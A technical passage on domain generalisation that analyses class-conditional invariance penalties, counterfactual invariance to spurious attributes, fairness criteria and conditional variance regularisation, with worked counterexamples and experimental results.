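Mahajan and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that if P(x_c | Y) is the same in every domain and x_c determines the label without noise, the class-conditional objective gives a classifier that generalises and whose Φ is independent of the domain given x_c.

The proof uses the conditional entropy H(d | z), the average uncertainty about the domain d once z is known. Its formulation comes from Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*. They showed that if x determines the label y, a representation that also determines y leaves at most H(d | y) of uncertainty about the domain. For two equally large domains, one with 50% positives and the other with 80%, that limit is 0.93 bits out of a possible 1.

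The proof has four steps:

1. Extra information cannot increase entropy, so H(d | y, Φ) ≤ H(d | y). Class-conditional invariance means that the two sides are equal.
2. Since P(x_c | Y) is the same in every domain, x_c also adds nothing about the domain once the label is known. This gives H(d | y, x_c) = H(d | y).
3. Conditioning the equality in step 1 on x_c gives H(d | y, x_c, Φ) = H(d | y, x_c).
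4. Since x_c determines y, dropping y from both sides gives H(d | x_c, Φ) = H(d | x_c).

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that Φ depends on x_c and no other feature that changes with the domain. The third step and this conclusion both have gaps.

### Conditioning on the stable feature

They justify the third step with d-separation. Φ does not cause x_c, so x_c cannot be a collider between the domain and Φ, and conditioning on it should not open a path. But this argument works only if the graph implies the independence in step 1. The network computes Φ from x, which includes features that the domain affects, so the graph contains the path D → x_a → x → Φ, which neither y nor x_c blocks. Unless Φ ignores those features, its independence from the domain must come from a cancellation, and the graph does not guarantee that the cancellation survives conditioning on x_c.

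Steps 1 and 2 establish that Φ and x_c are each independent of the domain given the label, but step 3 needs the pair (Φ, x_c) to be independent of the domain given the label. Inferring this from steps 1 and 2 would require a rule called composition. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, explains that composition holds for jointly Gaussian variables but not in general. It can fail with three binary variables even when all eight combinations of their values are possible.

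A small example breaks the step. Let the stable feature be x_c = (y, b), where b is a fair coin independent of the label and the domain. Number the two domains 0 and 1, suppose the input reveals d, and let

$$\Phi=(y,\ b\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d)$$

where XOR gives 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they are equal. The second entry of Φ is b in domain 0 and 1 − b in domain 1, which is a fair coin either way. So Φ ⊥ D | Y holds, and x_c ⊥ D | Y holds as well. But anyone who knows both b and b XOR d can work out d. If the domains are equally large and have the same class frequencies, H(d | x_c) is 1 bit while H(d | x_c, Φ) is 0.

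This disproves the entropy equality but not the claim about generalisation. A head that uses only y from this Φ predicts correctly in both domains, and it will also do so in a new domain as long as Φ still contains y.

Assuming *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from d-separation in the graph, would rule out such cases. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists XOR relations, deterministic functions and cancelling paths among the ways faithfulness can fail. In discrete and linear Gaussian systems, exact failures have probability zero if the parameters are random. That gives little reason to assume faithfulness here, because a class-conditional penalty trains Φ to make the dependence on the domain cancel.

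### Representations that copy the label

The proposition's conclusion has a more serious problem. If Φ(x) = y for every training example, then Φ is constant within each class, so it has the same distribution in every training domain and Φ ⊥ D | Y holds, whichever features Φ used to get the label. The predicted class of any network with no training errors is such a Φ.

A small change to the two-dimensional example turns this into a counterexample to Proposition 1. Keep α at 1, 2 and 0, but let x_c range from 1 to 3 for positives and from −2 to 0 for negatives in all three domains. P(x_c | Y) is now the same everywhere, as the proposition requires. The coordinate x₁ has these ranges:

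| Domain | x₁, positives | x₁, negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
| Test | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 |

Let Φ be 1 when x₁ ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. Φ equals the label on every training example, so the training error and the class-conditional penalty are both zero. It also satisfies the proposition's entropy equality, because y adds nothing once x_c is known. But x₁ is below 2 for half of the test positives, so accuracy drops to 75%. A representation can therefore satisfy the equality and still depend on features that change with the domain.

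The proposition still supports a weaker claim. If P(x_c | Y) is the same in every domain, x_c passes the class-conditional test, so the penalty does not count against it. But many other representations also pass, and the penalty does not distinguish between them. A representation that copies the label can also rely on the right features. In the original two-dimensional example, a Φ that equals 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 has zero penalty and generalises perfectly.

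The chest X-rays with shifted lungs show the same problem. In every training source, the images without pneumonia are the shifted ones, so a Φ that encodes only whether the lungs are shifted matches the label exactly. Its class-conditional penalty is zero at any λ. A classifier using this Φ would predict pneumonia for every unshifted test image.

More varied training domains would help. In the modified example, the threshold at 2 would misclassify examples from a third training domain with α = 0, and these errors would reveal the problem. Vuong and colleagues make the related argument that conditions that guarantee generalisation cannot be verified from a limited number of training domains.

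### The slab experiment

Mahajan and colleagues also tested class-conditional penalties on synthetic data in which the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. They adapted it from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), who introduced slab data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to study how strongly training favours simple features. Each input has two features:

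- **The linear feature** lies between 0.1 and 1 for positives and between −1 and −0.1 for negatives. With probability p, a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 replaces it, whatever the label. The noise level p is 0 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the target domain.
- **The slab feature** lies in one of seven bands between −1 and 1, whose labels alternate. In every domain, the band disagrees with the label 10% of the time.

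The linear feature is spurious, since it carries no information in the target domain. The slab feature is stable but harder to learn, because it needs six cut points instead of one. Each domain had 1,000 examples, and the network's representation layer had 100 units. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with the selected penalty weight:

| Method | λ | Training 1 | Training 2 | Target |
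|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 100.0 | 96.0 | 57.6 |
| CDANN | 0.01 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| C-MMD | 0.1 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| C-CORAL | 0.1 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 64.7 |
| RandMatch | 1.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 59.5 |
| PerfMatch | 1.0 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 77.8 |

The standard deviations of the target accuracies range from 2.5 to 6.6 points, so only C-CORAL and PerfMatch stand out clearly from ERM. Matching the overall distributions gave similar results, from 53.0% for DANN to 63.1% for CORAL. PerfMatch pulls together examples from different domains that lie in the same slab, so it uses information that the other methods lacked about which feature was stable and which slab each example was in.

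### Can the linear feature satisfy the constraint?

Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simpler, and then keeps it because it can also satisfy the class-conditional constraint. They write that a slight shift in the feature's distribution would be enough to satisfy the constraint.

Under the paper's own noise model, a Φ that depends only on the linear feature cannot meet the class-conditional constraint exactly and still carry information about the label. Let A be the distribution of Φ for positives without noise, B its distribution for negatives without noise, and N its distribution under noise. The positives have distribution A in the first training domain and 0.9A + 0.1N in the second, and these are equal only if A = N. The same argument for the negatives gives B = N, so A = B and Φ has the same distribution for both classes.

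The argument extends to a Φ that uses both features. For each class, the second training domain is a mixture of 90% clean examples and 10% noisy ones, and every target example is noisy. If the two training domains match exactly, the clean and noisy examples of each class must have the same distribution under Φ, so the target domain matches too. With the same class frequencies, accuracy would be equal in all three domains. It could not exceed 90%, because the only useful feature in the target domain, the slab, is right 90% of the time. CDANN, C-MMD and C-CORAL scored 99.9% in one training domain, 96.0% in the other and at most 64.7% in the target, so none of them came close to meeting the constraint.

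Weak penalties are part of the explanation. Only a tenth of the examples in the second domain are noisy, so the difference between the training domains' means is a tenth as large as the difference between the means of clean and noisy examples, and its square is a hundredth as large. With a single Gaussian kernel that never exceeds 1, squared MMD is at most 2. The C-MMD penalty, summed over both classes, is therefore at most 2 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.04, or 0.004 after multiplying by λ = 0.1.

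A classifier that uses only the slabs has an average cross-entropy loss of at least 0.325, while one that also uses the linear feature can reach about 0.016. Giving up the linear feature would therefore raise the classification loss by about 0.31 and lower the penalty by at most 0.004. At λ = 10, the largest value in the search, it could lower the penalty by at most 0.4.

Training-domain validation also favoured weak penalties, because a network that satisfied the constraint could score at most 90% on the held-out data, while one that ignored it could score 98%. For every distribution-matching method, the search selected the smallest λ available.

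Raising λ may not be enough. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, started six methods from networks that had already learned to ignore colour on Colored MNIST, and used the largest penalty weight in each method's search range. Training still moved the networks back towards relying on colour. When they started from random weights, all nine methods they tried failed at all five penalty weights. None of these methods, which included IRM, used a class-conditional penalty, so the evidence is indirect.

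Class-conditional matching has not done well on real images either. Vuong and colleagues report that CDANN averaged 62.0% accuracy over five image benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for ERM. They attribute this to a conflict between matching and accuracy under label shift, but the theorem they cite is about the overall distribution of Φ, which CDANN does not try to equalise when class frequencies differ across domains.

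The other part of the explanation is how networks train. Even without a penalty, the best classifier for the pooled training data would score 90% in the target domain. It would use the slabs when the linear feature is in the noisy range, as it is for every target example, and the linear feature otherwise. ERM scored 57.6%, so the network barely learned the slabs. Only about 100 of the 2,000 training examples were noisy, so learning the slabs would have done little to reduce the training error.

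Shah and colleagues found the same preference with no change of domain. They trained networks on data with a linear feature that allows 95% accuracy because of its 10% noise, and many seven-band slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored about 95%. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%, although networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100%.

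PerfMatch's better result also seems to come from learning the slabs, because it did not satisfy its own constraint. If it had given all examples in the same slab the same representation, its accuracy could not have exceeded 90% in any domain, but it scored 99.9% in the first. The gain also appears on the noisy training examples. A network with 99.9% accuracy on clean examples and 77.8% on noisy ones would score 97.7% in the second training domain, and PerfMatch scored 97.8%.

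## Which causal structures justify class-conditional invariance

Many datasets record a spurious attribute directly, such as a patient's sex or a film's genre. A penalty can then compare examples with different values of that attribute instead of examples from different domains. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) works out when such a penalty should compare only examples of the same class. This depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse, and on how the attribute became associated with the label.

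### A recorded attribute instead of a domain

Veitch and colleagues warn against reading the recorded attribute, Z, as a domain label, although the formulas look alike. Their method needs only one training domain, as long as every value of Z occurs in it. In their setting, a new domain is one where the association between Z and the label differs in strength or direction.

Product reviews illustrate the difference, with Z as the star score and the website as the domain. If the task is to predict a review's quality, changing only the score should not change the prediction. But reviews written for different websites may differ in quality, so there is no reason to require the same prediction across websites.

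Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that the output of a predictor f stays the same whichever value Z takes:

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

except on a set of cases with probability zero. This is a formal version of a common stress test, in which someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same.

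An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect, which corresponds here to the stable feature x_c. Other parts of the input may have causal links to both Z and the label. If those parts add no information about the label once x_c and Z are known, the association between Z and the label is *purely spurious*.

Ordinary data show each input with only one value of Z, so they can't be used to check counterfactual invariance directly. But the causal graph implies an independence that every invariant predictor satisfies, and this independence can be tested on ordinary data. Theorem 3.2 of the paper gives it for three cases.

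**In the anti-causal case, the label causes the input.** A film critic has an opinion, Y, and writes a review that expresses it. Genre, Z, also affects the text, and it is associated with Y because fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than fans of horror. The open path between Z and x_c ends with the arrow Y → x_c, so conditioning on Y blocks it. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which is class-conditional invariance with Z in place of the domain.

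**The input causes the label, and a common cause links the label to Z.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, so the text causes the label. Z is the review's sentiment. Book reviews may be more positive than others, and book buyers may vote "helpful" more readily. An invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z. Y is a collider on the path x_c → Y ← product type → Z, so conditioning on Y would open the path.

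**The input causes the label, and selection links the label to Z.** Suppose the same dataset omits some reviews that are both negative and unhelpful. The path is x_c → Y → inclusion ← Z. Training on the dataset conditions on inclusion, which opens the path, and conditioning on Y closes it again. The condition is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided the association is purely spurious. If sentiment also affected helpfulness through the text, Y would be a collider between x_c and Z, and conditioning on Y would open another path.

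Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters:

- **Film ratings:** 70% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews are positive. Praise for the script, x_c, appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones.
- **Helpfulness with a common cause:** Half of all reviews are detailed. Book reviews are all positive in tone and clothing reviews all negative. The probability of a "helpful" label is 0.1, plus 0.4 if the review is detailed and 0.4 if it is about a book.
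- **Helpfulness with selection:** Half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their tone. Readers find 80% of the detailed ones helpful and 20% of the others. The dataset omits half of the unhelpful negative reviews.

The table gives the share of reviews with the stable feature, for each value of Z:

| Case | Values of Z | All reviews | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | romance, horror | 62%, 44% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
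| Common cause | positive, negative | 50%, 50% | 64%, 83% | 17%, 36% |
| Selection | positive, negative | 50%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |

A marginal penalty discourages use of the stable feature in the top and bottom rows, and a conditional penalty does so in the middle row. Veitch and colleagues compute both penalties as the MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1.

The conditional penalty also needs examples with both values of Z in each class. Recording which chest X-rays have shifted lungs would therefore not help, because neither class contains both shifted and unshifted images.

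### Why the condition is necessary but not sufficient

Counterfactual invariance concerns individual inputs, while the independence in Theorem 3.2 concerns distributions. Suppose a classifier detects a film's genre, then predicts the rating from comments about the plot for horror and comments about the acting for comedy. Each kind of comment indicates the rating correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. The error rate is 20% for each genre and each class, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds. But changing only the genre would change the prediction whenever the two kinds of comment disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of reviews.

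Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees that any minimum share of predictions stays the same when Z changes. For example, if a binary output is 1 half of the time for each value of Z, the data fit both a model in which changing Z never changes the output and one in which it always does. They also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses no variable that Z affects. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. This is a serious problem for attributes such as race, which may influence nearly everything recorded about a person, but less so for a film's genre, because a reader can plausibly separate a review's verdict from its subject.

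The gap matters less for accuracy. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider new domains that change only how common each value of Z is within each class. Let R(z, y) be the average loss on examples with attribute z and label y. The overall risk is then

$$R=\sum_y P(y)\sum_z P(z\mid y)\,R(z,y)$$

If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, then R(z, y) is the same for every z, so changing P(z | y) does not affect the total. This argument requires the label to cause the input, so that the distribution of inputs given y and z stays fixed. The classifier that switches between plot and acting would fail a stress test on a third of reviews, but its accuracy would stay at 80% no matter how the link between genre and rating changed.

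Someone who can edit the inputs can avoid the gap by enforcing invariance directly. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this without retraining. A second language model rewrites each text once for every value of Z, and they average the classifier's predictions over the rewrites. They assume that the label causes the text and that the classifier has learned the true training probabilities. Z then adds a constant to the log-odds:

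$$\log\frac{P(z\mid Y=1)}{P(z\mid Y=0)}$$

For example, let Z = 1 for 75% of positives and 25% of negatives. A text whose other content implies a 0.50 probability of being positive gets 0.75 with Z = 1 and 0.25 with Z = 0, which average to 0.50. A text at 0.80 gets 0.92 and 0.57, which average to 0.75. Averaging therefore preserves the order of the texts but distorts the probabilities.

Matton and colleagues also derive weights that remove the distortion, but these depend on the training distribution. On two text benchmarks and six language models, a procedure that chose between estimated and equal weights often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data with no association between Z and Y. Its invariance still depends on rewrites that change Z without changing anything relevant to the label.

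### What invariance guarantees in a new domain

Veitch and colleagues call two domains *causally compatible* if they share a causal graph and class frequencies, and differ only in the distribution of the common cause or in the selection rule. They show in Theorem 4.2 that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in the training domain also has the lowest risk of all such predictors in any compatible domain. The theorem holds in all three cases, with some extra assumptions when the input causes the label.

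In the anti-causal case, the proof uses Bayes' rule. The best invariant predictor is P(Y | x_c), which depends only on P(x_c | Y) and P(Y). Neither changes between compatible domains.

If the input causes the label and there is a common cause, the association must be purely spurious, and x_c and the common cause must have additive effects on the label. To see why, suppose that 90% of detailed book reviews and 10% of brief ones are helpful, with the rates reversed for clothing. If half of all reviews are detailed, half are helpful whatever the mix of products. But a detailed review is helpful with probability 0.82 when 90% of the reviews are about books, and 0.18 when 10% are. A predictor that uses only the level of detail is therefore invariant to sentiment but still wrong in a new domain where the mix has changed this way.

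The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. Theorem 4.4 adds that the best of them also has the smallest worst-case risk among *all* predictors, if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z that occurs appears with more than one label. This can fail if the association is not purely spurious. For example, an input might equal 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. Changing Z can change this input, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and give a constant answer, even though an input of 1 means Y = 1 in every domain.

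The two-dimensional counterexample in the previous section is consistent with these guarantees because it violates causal compatibility in two ways. Its test domain has a value of α that never occurs in training, and the distribution of x_c within each class also changes.

### The link to equalised odds

The same conditions appear in fairness research, with Z as a protected attribute. There, f(X) ⊥ Z is *demographic parity* and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is *equalised odds*, which for a yes-or-no classifier means equal true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on the causal graph.

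Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended this to calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X), which has the form of the IRM condition. They simulated a protected attribute in a dataset on income and introduced three kinds of bias:

| Source of bias | Matching condition | Gap in the matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded label that depend on Z | Demographic parity | −0.0005 |
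| Selection that depends on the label and Z | Equalised odds | −0.0021 |
| Selection that depends on the predictors and Z | Calibration | 0.0040 |

Gaps in the conditions that did not match ranged from 0.08 to 0.82 in size. Their theorem makes fairness equivalent to the matching condition only by assuming faithfulness, which rules out cancellations like those in the plot-and-acting example. Any representation that produces the right cancellation achieves a low penalty, so the experiment supports using the condition to detect unfairness more than to certify fairness.

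Makar and D'Amour tested equalised odds on chest X-rays, with sex as Z. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women and 90% of those without it were men. An ordinary network scored best on data like the training set, but its score fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia changed.

They also found that C-MMD was unstable when applied to sex instead of domain. Only 3% of the training patients were men with pneumonia, or about two in a batch of 64. Their alternative, from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021), weights each example by P(y)P(z)/P(y, z) to make sex and pneumonia independent, then compares the sexes with both classes pooled. Men with pneumonia get a weight of 6.6 and men without it 0.73. This version did worse than C-MMD on data like the training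 set and better on the test sets least like it. Large weights can also make the estimate noisy, so neither version is always preferable.

### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model. In one experiment, the label was whether an Amazon review had a high star rating, and a coin toss decided Z. They attached a meaningless suffix to common words according to Z, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that Z and the label agreed 30% of the time.

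Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual for each review. With the conditional penalty, which matches this anti-causal setup, swapping changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. With the marginal penalty it changed at least 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also made the classifier much less accurate. So the conditional penalty, which acts on distributions, came close to producing invariance for individual reviews, although the theory does not guarantee this.

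They also used unaltered reviews, with high or low star ratings as a proxy for sentiment. One task was to predict whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, where the label causes the text. The other was to predict whether readers found the review helpful, where the text causes the label. The training association was again 0.3. To test for invariance, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

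In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. The penalty that matched the graph also gave the best accuracy when the association changed, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. Without a penalty, accuracy on the helpfulness task fell below chance when the association reached 0.8.

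The helpfulness task is partly artificial because the researchers created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. Sentiment therefore affects the label directly instead of sharing a cause with it. The marginal condition still follows from the graph because Y remains a collider, but the experiment does not show how often real confounding takes this form.

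MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. Second sentences with words such as "not" are much more often contradictions, an association that nobody introduced on purpose. Veitch and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by the presence of a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

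### Several attributes at once

Kaur and colleagues extend this approach to datasets with several spurious attributes. They distinguish four kinds of shift by how an attribute relates to the label. The table gives the condition that x_c satisfies for each, depending on the direction of the arrow between x_c and Y:

| Shift | Relation between Z and Y | Example | If x_c → Y | If Y → x_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
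| Independent | None | Rotation of a digit | x_c ⊥ Z and x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y | x_c ⊥ Z and x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y |
| Causal | Y affects Z | Background chosen to suit a bird | x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y | x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y |
| Confounded | Common cause | Sentiment and helpfulness | x_c ⊥ Z | x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y |
| Selected | Both affect inclusion | Omitted negative reviews | x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y | x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y |

If the distribution of x_c also differs between domains, each independence condition must also be conditional on the domain D. For example, the condition for a causal shift becomes x_c ⊥ Z | Y, D.

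Their main theorem states that no single condition is valid for all four shifts. The proof compares the conditions in the table's column for x_c → Y. Conditioning on Y is required under a causal shift but invalid under a confounded shift, so a method with one fixed penalty must be wrong for some dataset, even among datasets with only one attribute.

The result depends on whether the label causes x_c or x_c causes the label. When the label causes x_c (an anti-causal problem), the paper's derivation shows that x_c ⊥ Z | Y is valid for every kind of shift. The strongest argument for class-conditional penalties on an attribute is that, in this case, they can be used without knowing how the attribute and label became associated.

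Kaur and colleagues also claim that any predictor whose risk stays the same under these shifts must satisfy the conditions. This is slightly too strong, because different predictions can have the same average loss. Suppose x_c agrees with a balanced binary label 80% of the time. A classifier could give each label a probability of 0.5 when Z = 0, and give the label indicated by x_c a probability of about 0.964 when Z = 1. Its average loss is 0.693 for each class and each value of Z, so its risk never changes, but its predictions depend on Z. The best predictor with constant risk uses only x_c and satisfies the conditions.

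Their algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), turns the table into penalties:

1. The user supplies a causal graph, or states which kind of shift applies to each recorded attribute.
2. For each attribute, the algorithm uses d-separation to check whether x_c is independent of it. If not, it looks for a set of other observed variables, possibly including Y, that makes them independent.
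3. It adds an MMD penalty for each condition it finds, holding fixed the variables in that condition, and trains the network on the classification loss plus these penalties.

To test CACM, they coloured and rotated handwritten digits. In the version with both changes, the training domains had rotations of 15° and 60° and the test domain 90°. Colour agreed with the binary label 90% and 80% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the highest possible accuracy without using colour was 75%. These are the test accuracies in percent:

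| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

C-MMD and CACM both hold the class fixed on the colour task, yet their scores differ by 41 points because they compare different groups. C-MMD compares the two domains within each class. If Φ is the colour, coded as 0 or 1, its mean within a class differs by only 0.1 between the domains, so the squared difference is 0.01. CACM compares the two colours within the same class and domain, where the difference and its square are both 1. CACM therefore penalises a representation that consists entirely of the spurious feature about a hundred times more than C-MMD does.

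On the rotation task, the attribute is the domain, so CACM had no extra information and did no better than the other methods. On the combined task, its 54.1% accuracy beat every other method but was only a little above guessing.

The experiments favour CACM in two ways. All methods used validation data from the test distribution, the oracle selection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject as a benchmark. CACM also received colour labels that the other methods did not. To address that, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods the attribute as a domain label on a synthetic dataset. CACM reached 89.3% and the best of the others reached 75.0%.

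The results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, are harder to interpret. C-MMD used the background as the domain, so it and CACM penalised violations of the same condition. The condition alone therefore cannot explain the gap in worst-group accuracy, which was 77.0% for C-MMD and 84.5% for CACM. CACM may have benefited from applying its penalty to the network's final scores instead of an earlier representation.

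A comparison on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, is more informative because it changes only the condition. Lighting was associated with the type of toy in training and not in the test domain:

| Condition on lighting, Z | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty (ERM) | 65.5% |
| x_c ⊥ Z | 72.7% |
| x_c ⊥ Z ∣ D | 76.2% |
| x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y | 79.7% |
| x_c ⊥ Z ∣ Y, D | 85.4% |

Even the wrong conditions beat ERM, so some of the improvement comes from using the attribute at all. Conditioning on the domain mattered because each domain contained different toys. On the coloured digits, where every domain had the same kinds of digit, conditioning on the domain added only 0.7 points. Accuracy was also much more sensitive to λ under the wrong condition. As λ rose to 100, accuracy fell below 40% with x_c ⊥ Z | D but stayed about the same with x_c ⊥ Z | Y, D.

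### Finding out which structure applies

Data can settle part of the question. Whether an attribute is associated with the label at all is a simple statistical test, and if it isn't, the shift is independent. To separate the other three kinds, Kaur and colleagues use the fact that the domain affects the attribute:

1. If Y ⊥ D | Z, the shift is selected.
2. Otherwise, if X ⊥ D | Z, Y, the shift is causal.
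3. Otherwise, it is confounded.

When the label Y affects Z (a causal shift) or shares a cause with it (a confounded shift), Z is a collider between Y and the domain, so holding Z fixed makes Y and the domain dependent. This distinguishes both shifts from selection. In a confounded shift, Y is also a collider between x_c and the common cause, so holding both Y and Z fixed makes x_c and the domain dependent, which does not happen in a causal shift.

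These tests were derived for inputs that cause the label, but they also lead to the right penalty in the anti-causal case. There, a confounded shift passes the test for a causal shift, but the penalty is still right because both shifts require conditioning on Y.

The assumptions are demanding. The dataset must record every spurious attribute, all those associated with the label must have the same kind of shift, and x_c must have the same distribution in every domain. The test on X also compares whole images or texts, which takes a lot of data. If domains differ in x_c, as in small NORB, the user cannot use the data to distinguish the three kinds of shift and has to decide which one applies.

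Kaur and colleagues argue that people often know how a dataset was generated even when they can't draw its full causal graph. MNLI supports this, because two different descriptions of it lead to the same conditional penalty. Kaur and colleagues classify negation words as an effect of the label, while Veitch and colleagues classify the whole text as an effect of the label.

The right penalty is less clear for satellite images. Kaur and colleagues classify region as a confounded attribute when the task is to identify land use. Under their main graph, this implies the marginal penalty. But land use arguably causes what the image shows, in which case the conditional penalty is correct. The causal direction can also be ambiguous for medical labels. Pneumonia causes the cloudy patch on an X-ray, but if the recorded label is only a radiologist's reading of that X-ray, the image causes the label.

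### When only the domain is recorded

Most domain generalisation datasets don't name the spurious feature. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) therefore ask what can be done with the domain label alone. Their example is a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and the use of eye drops affect the photographs, and nobody lists these factors in advance.

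They assume that domains differ only in the distribution of an unobserved common cause of Z and the label. An invariant representation then satisfies one of three conditions:

- **The label causes the input:** Φ ⊥ D | Y. Eye disease and retinal photographs are an example.
- **The input causes the label, and the common cause also affects the label:** Φ ⊥ D. An example is the helpfulness of reviews for different types of product.
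- **The input mixes causes and effects of the label, and only the causes are free of Z's influence:** Y ⊥ D | Φ. An example is diagnosis from a large set of medical tests.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and enforcing the wrong one can increase dependence on the spurious features. Wang and Veitch note that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, and suggest this is why Tachet des Combes and colleagues found consistent gains from matching within classes instead of overall.

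Class-conditional matching across domains is justified only if the distribution of the stable features x_c given the label, P(x_c | Y), is the same in every domain. Two clinics might both see eye disease but at different stages, and the stable features of their patients would then differ within the class. The causal graph of Mahajan and colleagues allows for this difference because it contains a path from the domain to x_c through the object, and conditioning on the label does not block that path.

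## Matching examples of the same object

Class-conditional matching is misleading when two clinics see an eye disease at different stages. Matching two photographs of the same eye, taken on the same day with different cameras, avoids this problem because the disease is at the same stage in both. Some methods therefore compare examples of the same object instead of the same class.

### Penalising the variance within a group

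Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group training examples that share both a label and an identity, such as photographs of one person wearing glasses. Their method, conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), penalises differences in the network's output within a group. Let S₁ to S_G be the groups, f(x) the network's score before it becomes a probability, and f̄_g the average score in group g. The penalty is

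$$\mathrm{Penalty}_{\text{CoRe}}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{i\in S_g}\big(f(x_i)-\bar f_g\big)^2$$

An example of unknown identity forms its own group and adds nothing to the penalty. The method therefore needs identities for only some examples and no domain labels. Variants of the penalty use the loss instead of the score, or the standard deviation instead of the variance.

In a group of two examples, the variance of the scores is a quarter of their squared difference. For example, scores of 1 and 3 have a variance of 1 and a squared difference of 4. CoRe is therefore a pair penalty on the network's outputs for examples of the same object.

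The first of two theorems about the penalty covers logistic regression on images in which the spurious features have a linear effect. Ordinary training almost surely gives those features some weight, so a large enough shift in them can make the loss arbitrarily large. With an infinitely strong penalty, CoRe approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any weights can achieve as the amount of data grows. Two images of the same object differ only along the spurious directions, and the penalty forces their scores to be equal, so the weights must be orthogonal to that difference. Once these differences span all the spurious directions, the weights ignore the spurious features entirely. This requires at least as many grouped observations as there are spurious directions.

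The second theorem covers more general models but only small shifts. Let ξ limit the size of the shift, measured relative to the spurious features' natural variance within a group, and let ζ be an upper bound on that variance. The worst-case loss is then

$$\sup_{\text{shift}\,\le\,\xi}\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\text{loss}]+\sqrt{\xi}\;C+O(\max\{\xi,\zeta\})$$

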